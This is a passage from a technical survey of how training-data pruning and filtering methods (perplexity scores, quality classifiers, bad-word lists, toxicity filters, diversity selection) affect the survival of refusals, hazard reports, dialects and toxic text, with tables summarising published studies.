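No range keeps both the refusal and the hazard report. Raising the keep fraction to 70% widens the middle range to the 15th–85th percentiles, which restores the refusal but still excludes the hazard report.

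In practice, a single sentence has little influence on whether it is kept, because developers score longer stretches of text. If a 30-token hazard report averaging 3.9 nats per token sits in a 2,048-token stretch that otherwise averages 2.3, it raises the stretch's perplexity only from 10.0 to 10.2. The report is then kept or removed along with the text around it.

Rare words can also lower the average surprise per token. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, break rare names into many pieces. If the first piece of a drug name has a surprise of 8 nats and each of the other four has 0.5, the name averages 2 nats per token, less than the stock refusal. This only happens if the name appeared often enough in the training data for the model to complete it.

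### Which range worked best

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the three ranges on a 7.6-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. They kept 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the data, trained a new model on each selection, and measured its perplexity on held-out text from the same source. Their reference models ranged from 124 million to 52 billion parameters. The middle range worked best and the low range worst. With the largest reference model, keeping the middle half of the data improved held-out perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and keeping the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%.

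The study also tested two scores that take more compute: EL2N, averaged over tokens, and a memorization score. To measure memorization, the researchers gave the reference model the first 32 tokens of a text and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced exactly. Both scores did about as well as random pruning. Pruning by memorization worked best when it kept the least memorized text, which would tend to remove a stock refusal repeated verbatim thousands of times.

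Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, showed that the best perplexity range depends on the dataset. They used a 125-million-parameter reference model to select training data for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. One dataset, the Pile, combines 22 sources and is about 16% general web pages. The other, Dolma, is 81% web pages from Common Crawl. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

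| Data used | Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The low-perplexity range again did worst, but the policy that worked best on Dolma did slightly worse than no pruning on the Pile. A developer therefore can't assume that a policy that works on one dataset will work on another, and a rare text kept in one may be pruned from the other. Both studies concern pretraining. In instruction-tuning experiments by Ivison and colleagues, random selection beat both the middle and high ranges.

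Ankner and colleagues also found that the better-scoring models were worse at predicting held-out text from the original datasets. Perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma. This would happen if the models got worse on the kinds of text that pruning removed, but an average over the whole test set can't show which kinds those were.

### How the reference model decides what is surprising

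A text's perplexity depends on the reference model used to score it. Ankner and colleagues distinguish two uses. If the reference model was trained on a random part of the dataset being pruned, perplexity roughly measures how difficult a text is. If it was trained on a curated collection such as Wikipedia, perplexity measures how far the text is from that collection. Wikipedia contains few first-person apologies, so a stock refusal would probably have high perplexity under a Wikipedia model and very low perplexity under a model trained on assistant conversations. A rule that removes high-perplexity text would then discard the refusal under the first model and keep it under the second.

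Marion and colleagues compared reference models trained on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl. With each at its best setting, pruning with the Wikipedia model led to held-out perplexity 0.69% better than pruning with the Common Crawl model. This supports using clean reference data to improve average performance, but it doesn't show whose writing the Wikipedia model ranked as surprising. Other researchers have tested perplexity filters on African American Language and on personal web pages. The reference model's training length also matters. Scores from a checkpoint 14% of the way through training barely separated useful text from useless text, whereas a checkpoint at 55% worked about as well as a fully trained model.

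More recent methods differ in how they treat surprising text. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes a model for completing computer code, discards the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity as already mastered and the 5% with the highest as often erroneous. Both invented sentences would survive a cut this small. The scoring is repeated for each family of models, since the same example can score differently under each. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) is about choosing which unlabeled examples to pay people to label. Its method keeps the lowest-perplexity examples and sets aside the rest as possibly noisy, then checks the rejected examples with a second quality score, so an unusual example can still be selected.

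### Evidence on rare and harmful text

Rare text should be surprising, other things being equal. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, using artificial languages whose grammars they controlled. For strings of different frequency, they measured the lowest loss a model reached on each string without training on it. The loss was lower for frequent strings because these share more grammar rules with the rest of the data. Surprise therefore depends on how rare a text's patterns are, and a text on a rare subject can still follow common patterns.

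That may explain why, contrary to the simple expectation, keeping high-perplexity text can remove most specialist text. When Ankner and colleagues kept the highest-perplexity half of the Pile, the shares of biomedical papers from PubMed Central, scientific papers from ArXiv and code from GitHub each fell by a factor of at least three. With a retention ratio of one third or less, at most about 17% of the text from these sources survived. The shares of two general web collections nearly doubled, so almost all of their text survived. Technical text is specialized, but much of it is formulaic. Code repeats the same constructions and papers repeat the same formatting commands, so a model that has seen plenty of both can predict them well. Anyone who kept the high range to protect specialist safety literature would probably have lost most of it.

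In the 3-billion-parameter models that Ankner and colleagues trained, pruning raised the overall average but lowered the score for symbolic problem solving, from 4.88 to 2.91 on the Pile and from 4.40 to 3.30 on Dolma. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a larger drop after keeping the middle half of a Dolma sample. The average score was higher than with random pruning (8.22 versus 5.78), but the score for symbolic problem solving was lower (7.91 versus 13.22). They suspect that the filter removed small but useful portions of mathematics and code.

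*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) is older but comes closest to measuring this directly for harmful text. Luccioni and Viviano scored 5.8 million Common Crawl pages with a language model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia, and divided the pages into equal thirds by perplexity. They searched for sexual content with a word list, and for hate speech with a word list and two classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT. The retention ratios below are calculated from the percentages they report, with the middle third's percentages derived from the other two thirds and the total.

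| Content | Keep lowest third | Keep middle third | Keep highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, 3 or more listed terms | 0.31 | 0.40 | 2.29 |
| Hateful, 3 or more listed terms | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.29 |
| Hateful, by HateSonar | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| Hateful, by DELIMIT | 1.10 | 0.82 | 1.08 |

Keeping the least surprising third would remove most of the sexually explicit pages and leave hate speech at close to its original share. Hateful sentences are often grammatical and made of common words, so their perplexity is typical. The three detectors also flagged different pages, which makes the smaller differences in the table hard to interpret. Developers want to remove most of this text, so the figures don't show what happens to text that teaches a model to recognize or refuse something harmful.

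No published study appears to have tracked what happens to refusals, hazard reports or other safety-critical examples under a perplexity filter. The claim that selecting low-perplexity text favors stock refusals and selecting high-perplexity text favors odd hazard reports is inferred from how the filter works, and what happened to the technical sources in the Pile is a reason to treat it with caution. A wrong guess could do serious harm, since models already learn rare facts poorly. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which openly available models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when given the patient's signs and symptoms. They don't separate the effect of pruning from that of scarcity in the original data.

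### Scores that use word frequency

Kim and Baek (2024), in *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models*, propose a score that favors rare words on purpose. For a text W of n words,

score(W) = (1/n) Σ_i ln( 1 / q(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)) ) + (1/n) Σ_i ln( 1 / f(w_i) )

where q is the probability from a small language model and f(w) is the share of all words in the dataset that are w. The first term is the logarithm of perplexity. The second ignores context and measures only how rare the words are. The policy discards the lowest scores.

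Suppose two passages both have an average loss of 3.0 nats, but the typical word frequency (the geometric mean) is 1 in 1,000 in one and 1 in 10,000 in the other. The second term of the score is then 6.9 for one and 9.2 for the other, giving totals of 9.9 and 12.2. Between equally informative passages, the method keeps the one with rarer words. Kim and Baek say this could preserve technical and medical terms, for example.

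They pruned a 3-billion-token sample of C4, a cleaned web dataset, and tested 125-million-parameter models on two other collections of text. The table gives the models' perplexity, where lower is better, after pruning by the combined score, by perplexity alone and at random. Without pruning, perplexity was 90.2 on One Billion Words and 52.2 on WikiText-103.

| Share discarded | One Billion Words | WikiText-103 |
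|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.8 / 86.9 / 93.4 | 48.4 / 51.7 / 52.3 |
| 50% | 84.1 / 91.1 / 97.1 | 54.2 / 58.3 / 59.6 |
| 90% | 138.7 / 147.2 / 165.4 | 90.2 / 115.0 / 135.3 |

The combined score performed best in every comparison. Some of the differences on One Billion Words may be noise, since discarding 30% at random gave 99.9 there and discarding 40% gave 93.7. Kim and Baek did not measure how much rare or safety-related text survived, so the score's advantage for such text is inferred only from the formula.

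Favoring rare words risks keeping garbage, which contains them too. Seo and colleagues found that the rarest tokens in Dolma were mainly stray symbols and fragments of other languages. Their filter uses the same average word frequency as Kim and Baek's second term, but discards documents far from the median in either direction. It also discards documents with an unusual spread of word frequencies, such as bare lists of nouns. It would therefore be quick to remove a document full of rare terms, which Kim and Baek's method would be among the first to keep. Which method is better depends partly on how much harm garbage does, and Mohri and colleagues describe pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text.

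Seo and colleagues also tested the effect of rarity directly. They mixed Chinese Wikipedia text into an English dataset and marked for removal the 5% of documents with the highest average word frequency and the 5% with the lowest. When the Chinese text amounted to 1% of the English, the filter marked nearly all of it. Above 20%, the filter marked about 10% of it, the same as random pruning would. The retention ratio rose from almost 0 to about 1 because the amount of Chinese text increased, while its quality stayed the same.

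They see this as an advantage because, they argue, a model can't learn a language from so little text. The argument is weaker for an English hazard report with unusual terms, because the model has already learned English and lacks only the fact. The result also applies only partly to perplexity, because when each method removed 10% of the data, about half of the documents that perplexity removed were also outliers by average word frequency.

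### Instruction-following difficulty

In instruction tuning, a high loss on an answer may only mean that the answer is unusual in itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, try to correct for this with instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares the loss on an answer A with and without its instruction Q:

IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

A low ratio means the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict. A ratio near 1 means the instruction barely helps, and Li and colleagues keep these examples as the difficult ones. They discard anything above 1, because an instruction that makes its answer harder to predict probably doesn't match it. *T-SHIRT* (2025) still uses this cutoff. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) divides perplexities instead of losses, which leaves the cutoff at 1 but can change the ranking below it.

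Dividing by L(A) cancels part of the answer's own rarity, so IFD should not favor or disfavor rare text as such. IFD's effect on refusals depends on what the reference model already does. Suppose the instruction is a dangerous request, and the stock refusal has a loss of 2.3 nats without the instruction. The losses below are invented.

| Reference model | Loss after the request | IFD | Likely result |
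|---|---|---|---|
| Already refuses such requests | 0.5 | 0.22 | Discarded as easy |
| Sometimes refuses | 2.0 | 0.87 | May be kept |
| Usually complies | 2.5 | 1.09 | Discarded as a mismatch |

The third row is the worrying one because the cutoff removes the refusal as a faulty example, even though a model that tends to comply has the most to learn from it.

Li and colleagues report good average results from training on about 5% of Alpaca, a set of 52,002 machine-written instruction examples. Human judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained on all the data in 49 of 100 comparisons, and rated 25 as ties. Selecting the answers with the highest loss given the instruction, which is the same as selecting by perplexity, did much worse than using all the data. Training on the 5% subset instead of the full set had mixed effects on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.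 Accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.5% for the first model they tried and from 47.0% to 44.2% for a newer one of similar size, but rose from 54.1% to 55.7% for a larger one.

The highest-IFD examples were mostly requests to write stories, generate lists or explain concepts, while the lowest were mostly sentence edits. The selected examples clustered in certain kinds of task rather than covering the full range. Li and colleagues did not count the refusals or rare topics among the examples they kept, but other researchers have examined how loss-based selection of instruction data affects safety.

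## Quality classifiers, word lists and toxicity filters for web text

Perplexity measures how well a reference model predicts a text, which is only loosely related to whether the text is worth learning from. Developers of web datasets therefore often use a quality classifier to select good text. They also use word lists to remove any page containing a listed word, and toxicity classifiers to remove pages that resemble text annotators called offensive.

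### How a quality classifier is built

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method of quality filtering. The developer collects a reference set of good text and an equally large sample of ordinary web pages. A program turns each document into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns to separate the two groups. The developer then scores the whole crawl with the classifier and keeps the top-scoring fraction.

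Choosing a reference set involves a social judgment. OpenAI's reference set for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, consisted of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined who produces such text. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sites were British and American news outlets.

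In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used a language model's ratings instead of a reference set. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. The judgment of quality therefore depends on the choice of "educational" as the standard and on how the language model applies it.

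In the usual recipe, ordinary web pages serve as the examples of bad text, and this choice affects the ranking as much as the reference set does. Nait Saada and colleagues show that an ideal classifier would give a text x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of that text in the reference set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two, so rarity alone does not lower a score. Suppose reports of chemical accidents make up 0.01% of the web and 0.05% of the reference set, while posts from patients' forums make up 0.2% and 0.02%. The rarer accident reports score about 0.83 and the forum posts about 0.09. With a cutoff at 0.8, the ratio has to be at least 4. A dialect that makes up 0.1% of the web would then need about 0.4% of the reference set to survive, so adding a few samples of it would not be enough.

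An experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues supports this reading. They divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score and trained models on web text filtered with increasing strictness. Stricter filtering made the models better at predicting the top tenth of the reference set and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, the part most like ordinary web pages. Filtering can therefore make a model worse at predicting some kinds of text even when the developer has included them among the good examples.

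A real classifier also responds to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. The new style changed the decision from discard to keep for 6 to 7% of the pages.

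The last choice is the cutoff. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cutoff of 3 on the educational scale keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (about 9%), and a cutoff of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion (36%). *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) uses an extremely low cutoff on its web text to remove only noise. For GPT-3, OpenAI sampled pages with a bias toward high scores, so a low-scoring page still had some chance of being kept.

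### Whose school newspaper scores well

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter favors, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They used 240 million words each of Common Crawl text and reference text, with the reference text split equally among Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages. Their copy told the two apart with 91.7% accuracy. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers are useful for this because the genre stays roughly constant while the writers' surroundings vary, and a school's address can be matched to census data.

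Across 968 schools, articles scored higher where the area was more urban, more adults had degrees, homes cost more and the school was larger. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. For example, a doubling of home values went with a rise of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the effects add up. The regression predicts that articles from a school in a fully urban area, where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, would score about 0.11 higher than those from a school in an area that is 80% rural, where 20% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000.

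These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 0.25 higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 0.05. The main comparison between schools does not control for subject, so part of the urban advantage may come from what students write about. The study measured only scores, so it does not show how much text each group would lose.

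Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality. There was no significant difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, and the essay question predicted the scores far better. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction. Since the filter does not separate reliable from unreliable news, there is little reason to expect it to pick out accurate safety advice.

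### Ten filters applied to pages with self-descriptions

Most web pages do not record who wrote them, but many websites have a page about their creator. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million such sites from Common Crawl and paired each self-description with another page from the same site. They used the self-descriptions to identify the site's subject, whether it belonged to a person or an organization, the person's occupation or other social role, and the country. They then applied ten filters to the paired pages: four quality classifiers, a perplexity filter, a set of rules about length and repetition, and four programs that identify English text.

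For each filter that scores pages, they simulated keeping only the top 10% of pages and, separately, removing only the bottom 10%. If pages were pruned at random, every percentage in the table would be about 10%.

| Reference text for the filter | Subject kept most in the top 10% | Subject removed most in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books, Reddit-linked pages | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
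| Reddit-linked pages | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |
| Wikipedia, scored by perplexity | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

The classifiers partly filter by subject, and which subjects they keep depends on both the reference text and the scoring method. The classifier and the perplexity filter in the last two rows both rely on Wikipedia, yet their rankings of the 50 subjects had a correlation of only 0.38.

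The classifiers' subject preferences also affect whose pages are kept. With the Reddit-linked reference set, 43% of game developers' pages scored in the top 10%, a retention ratio of 4.3. The classifier in the first row put 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom 10%. Removing that bottom 10% would keep 67% of home inspectors' pages and 90% of all pages, a retention ratio of 0.74. A home inspector's site might explain how to spot dangerous wiring, or it might only advertise a service. Lucy and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of page, so the filter could remove useful safety information, but the figure does not establish that it would.

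Individuals' pages did better than organizations' pages under all the filters, partly because organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite because organizations can afford editors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the quality filters, but a country's filter scores were not significantly related to its economic output.

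Geography mattered most for the language filters. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were partly in another language, and in others the filter mistook English text full of foreign names for another language. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four language filters after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and length. A developer may therefore lose these pages before any quality classifier runs.

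### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

Filtering with a word list involves no training or ranking. The best-studied case is C4, the cleaned web dataset, whose developers removed every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to an effort to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list was not designed for filtering web pages, and a word that is unwelcome as a suggestion may be appropriate in an article.

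Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the list and found that the list removes about 8% of the pages, reducing 395 million documents to 365 million. They grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups of largely sexual pages. Other groups concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most were offensive or sexual, so the list often removed what its users wanted to remove.

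Dodge and colleagues estimated which variety of English each document resembled, using a program trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to census data. The list removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. Dividing each group's survival rate by the overall rate of 92% gives retention ratios of about 0.63, 0.74 and 1.02.

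Word lists match words regardless of who is speaking or why. They remove pages that quote a slur in order to condemn it, although such pages can help a model recognize abuse. They also keep pages that express contempt in polite words, which can teach a model to produce abuse.

A toxicity classifier learns from whole comments that people have labeled, so it can in principle use context, but it also learns the labelers' views. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that ratings from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, matched the attitudes of conservative, white, female annotators, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic. The choice of annotators therefore shapes a toxicity classifier as the choice of reference text shapes a quality classifier.

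### African American Language in 12 corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 12 collections of pretraining text. They use the name African American Language for the rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans speak. They used the same program as Dodge and colleagues to count the documents for which African American Language was the most likely label.

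| Collection | Filtering | Share of documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Light | 0.18% |
| C4 without its word list | Rules and language filter | 0.11% |
| C4 | Same, plus word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules and language filter | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules and quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb plus educational classifier | 0.0009% |

The shares fall as filtering gets stricter, but most of these collections also differ in their sources, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of a filter. The RedPajama-v2 figure comes from a sample and has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. Two pairs in the table allow a closer comparison because each consists of a collection and a filtered version of it. Based on the full counts, the retention ratio (the share after filtering divided by the share before) is about 0.68 for the C4 word list, close to the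 result from Dodge and colleagues, and about 0.03 for the educational classifier. If both figures are right, selecting for good text reduced this group's share far more than filtering out bad words.

These ratios, though, are for documents flagged by a program that is often wrong. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to judge 1,054 flagged texts from C4. The annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The share was 44.7% among texts to which the program gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but 23.0% among those above 90%. Many of the wrongly flagged texts were lists of search terms or the names of rap artists. An educational classifier would probably give such pages a low score regardless of who wrote them, so the ratio of 0.03 may reflect the removal of spam as well as dialect.

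Even text with dialect features may not represent the people who speak the dialect. About 12% of the flagged C4 documents shared phrases of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Annotators judged that 51% of the texts in which they found dialect features were probably not written by a native speaker. Some of those texts came from companies imitating the dialect in advertising. Increasing the share of flagged text would therefore be a poor way to increase the share of natural speech.

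Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. They used 235,490 documents that the program labeled African American Language with a probability of at least 80%, and an equal number that it labeled White Mainstream English at the same threshold. Thirteen of the filters, including language and toxicity filters, gave the African American Language documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers with Wikipedia in their reference text, even though Wikipedia contains little of the dialect. Evidently, text in a style that is rare in the reference set does not always score lower.

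The count of 13 is limited evidence for three reasons. Several of the filters share reference text, so they are not independent tests. The first group's documents were shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens against 785, and Gururangan and Lucy both found that longer documents tend to score higher. Most seriously, the test used documents above the 80% mark, where annotators had found dialect features in less than a third of the C4 texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the first group's documents were not in African American Language.

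A second test avoids that problem by using text from known sources, namely transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the other two sources, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. However, transcripts of natural speech are scarce online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of a dataset more than the filters do.

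### Filtering images by their captions

For image datasets, developers score quality by how well each caption matches its image. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, converts images and captions into lists of numbers that are close together when the caption fits the image, and developers keep the closest pairs. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for data filtering, and kept the top 30%.

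CLIP was trained on English captions. The filter kept 48% of the image-text pairs with English captions, 1.6 times the overall rate, which would raise their share of the data from 35.5% to about 57%. Among other languages, those from Western Europe had the highest retention rates. The filter kept captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" less often than captions with other identity words, even though CLIP was not trained to detect offensive text.

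Hong and colleagues also had face-recognition software estimate the gender and age of people in about 11,000 images with one face. Images labeled male outnumbered those labeled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, in which a group that is already smaller loses a larger share of its data. The filter also removed images of older women and younger men at higher rates than images of the opposite sex at the same ages.

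Their results for race do not follow that pattern. Using CLIP's own representation of faces, they found that images labeled Black had the highest survival rate, followed by those labeled Latino, White and Asian. About two thirds of the images were labeled White, yet two smaller groups had higher survival rates, so a group's size does not reliably predict how a filter treats it. Software guessed all these labels from appearance. Some groups' images may also come from websites with better captions, and the audit could not separate that effect from the effect of the people shown.

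### What filtering gains and what toxic text can teach

There is strong evidence that filtering helps on the measures developers usually use. Penedo and colleagues report that models trained on FineWeb-Edu beat those trained on every other open web dataset on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. On the knowledge test MMLU, FineWeb-Edu matched the final score of the Matrix dataset with almost ten times fewer tokens. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on text selected with five reference sets. For four of the five, accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the researchers kept less of the web crawl. The contrary result from Mohri and colleagues may matter only at much larger scales.

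Filters also remove some text that is harmful to the groups it concerns. Annotators in the study by Deas and colleagues judged a larger share of texts inappropriate or stereotyping in C4 without the word-list filter than with it, though they rarely agreed on which texts those were. Lucy and colleagues add that some writers would rather not have their pages in a training set.

The benchmarks that show the gain are poorly suited to showing the losses. Deas and colleagues point out that these benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. A model could therefore get much worse at understanding the dialect without scoring lower on them. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality classifiers work mainly by removing noise, which suggests that a lenient cutoff might keep more unusual text and still provide much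 of the benefit. However, accuracy in their experiments usually kept rising as the cutoff got stricter, which is evidence against this.

A model may need examples of abuse to recognize it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from the C4 dataset plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25% of the training data.

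More forum text made the untreated model more toxic, but also better at detecting toxicity and easier to detoxify. According to the researchers, a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, the representation becomes more distinct. One of their treatments, steering, uses this directly. It finds the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes.

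The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% forum text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on answers to prompts about 13 demographic groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a rise indicates damage to the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% forum | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
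| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

After every treatment, the model trained on toxic forum text was less toxic than the model trained without it. The difference was small after fine-tuning on example answers and large after DPO and steering. Strong steering damaged the forum-text model more than the other model. But weak steering was enough to make the forum-text model less toxic than the other model was under strong steering, with much less damage. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% forum text and then shrank.

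The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the model trained only on C4 and 38.5% of the time against the one also trained on forum text. This 15-prompt difference could be due to chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

The experiment is a good reason to doubt that removing all toxic text is the safest policy, but it gives little guidance on how much to keep. The models were small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and the toxic text came from a single forum. The comparison dataset, C4, had already been filtered with its word list, so the results may not carry over to web text that still contains some abuse. The toxicity ratings came from Perspective and would reflect any bias it has. It is also unclear whether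 a model needs the abuse itself or could learn the same distinction from pages that quote and criticize abuse.

### Lost language varieties and lost opinions

These studies measure group differences in how people write, what they write about, where they live or who they appear to be, but not in what they think. Speakers of African American Language disagree with one another about politics and religion as other people do, and many also write in standard English. A filter could therefore remove nearly all text in the dialect and barely change the range of opinions in the dataset, or remove most of one side of an argument while keeping every dialect in proportion.

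The closest evidence on viewpoint in these studies is a correlation in the school newspaper data, where schools in counties that leaned Democratic in 2016 tended to have higher quality scores. But those counties are also more urban and have more graduates, both of which went with higher scores. In addition, the county's adults cast the votes, while students wrote the articles. Opinion pieces about the election also scored higher, but this shows only that the filter favors the subject, not which side it favors.

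Word lists may come closer to removing opinions. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list had removed pages containing legislative debates about same-sex marriage, but did not record which positions those pages took. Removing such pages leaves less of the debate in the data, and it would remove more of one side's views if that side used listed words more often.

For a direct test similar to the Wikipedia rewriting experiment, researchers could write several opinions on one question, each in two varieties of English, and score them all. Comparing the two versions of each opinion would show how much the scores depend on language variety, and comparing different opinions in the same variety would show how much they depend on viewpoint. For an ideal quality classifier, the formula for s(x) implies that an opinion would gain if it is more common in the reference text than on the web, and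 lose if it is less common, whether or not most people hold it.

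## Diversity selection and deduplication

Diversity methods compare examples with one another and discard those that resemble something already kept, whereas difficulty, perplexity and quality scores rate each example on its own. Diversity methods seem well suited to protecting rare examples, which should resemble little else, but the result depends on how the developer measures similarity.

The usual measure starts from embeddings. The numbers in an embedding act as coordinates of a point in space, and items with similar content tend to land near each other. Developers often measure closeness by cosine similarity:

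cos(a, b) = Σ_i a_i b_i / ( √(Σ_i a_i²) × √(Σ_i b_i²) )

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Moser and colleagues stress that distance-based selection methods depend heavily on the quality of the embeddings.

### Farthest-first selection and cluster sampling

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a small set of images worth paying people to label. They treated this as the k-center problem: choose k examples so that the largest distance from any example to its nearest chosen one is as small as possible. Finding the exact answer can take too long, so developers often use a farthest-first procedure:

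1. Start with at least one chosen example.
2. Measure how far every other example is from its nearest chosen one.
3. Add the example for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set is full.

The covering radius, the largest distance left at the end, is at most twice the smallest achievable. Sener and Savarese prove that if a model fits the chosen examples perfectly, its average loss on the whole dataset is very likely below a limit that grows with the covering radius. The proof assumes that the right answer changes only gradually across the space. Safety-critical examples can break this assumption, since changing one word may turn a harmless instruction into a dangerous one.

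Cluster sampling first groups the embeddings, usually with k-means. This algorithm places k centers, assigns each example to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, then repeats the last two steps. The developer then keeps the examples nearest the centers, or draws some from each cluster at random. Drawing the same number from each cluster favors small clusters. If one cluster has 10 examples and another has 1,000, taking 10 from each keeps all of the first and 1% of the second.

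Drawing equally from each cluster can even out a skewed dataset without group labels. In *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026), an image generator trained on data selected this way produced a more even mix of personal attributes than one trained on all the data. Another approach is to make examples less likely to be chosen if similar ones already have been. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (Tremblay, Barthelmé and Amblard, 2018) proves that, in a mathematical limit, one version of this method draws from every cluster, however small.

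### A worked example on a line

Suppose the embeddings have one dimension. There are 101 ordinary examples, one at every 0.1 from 0 to 10, and two isolated examples at −5 and 16. The developer can keep three of the 103.

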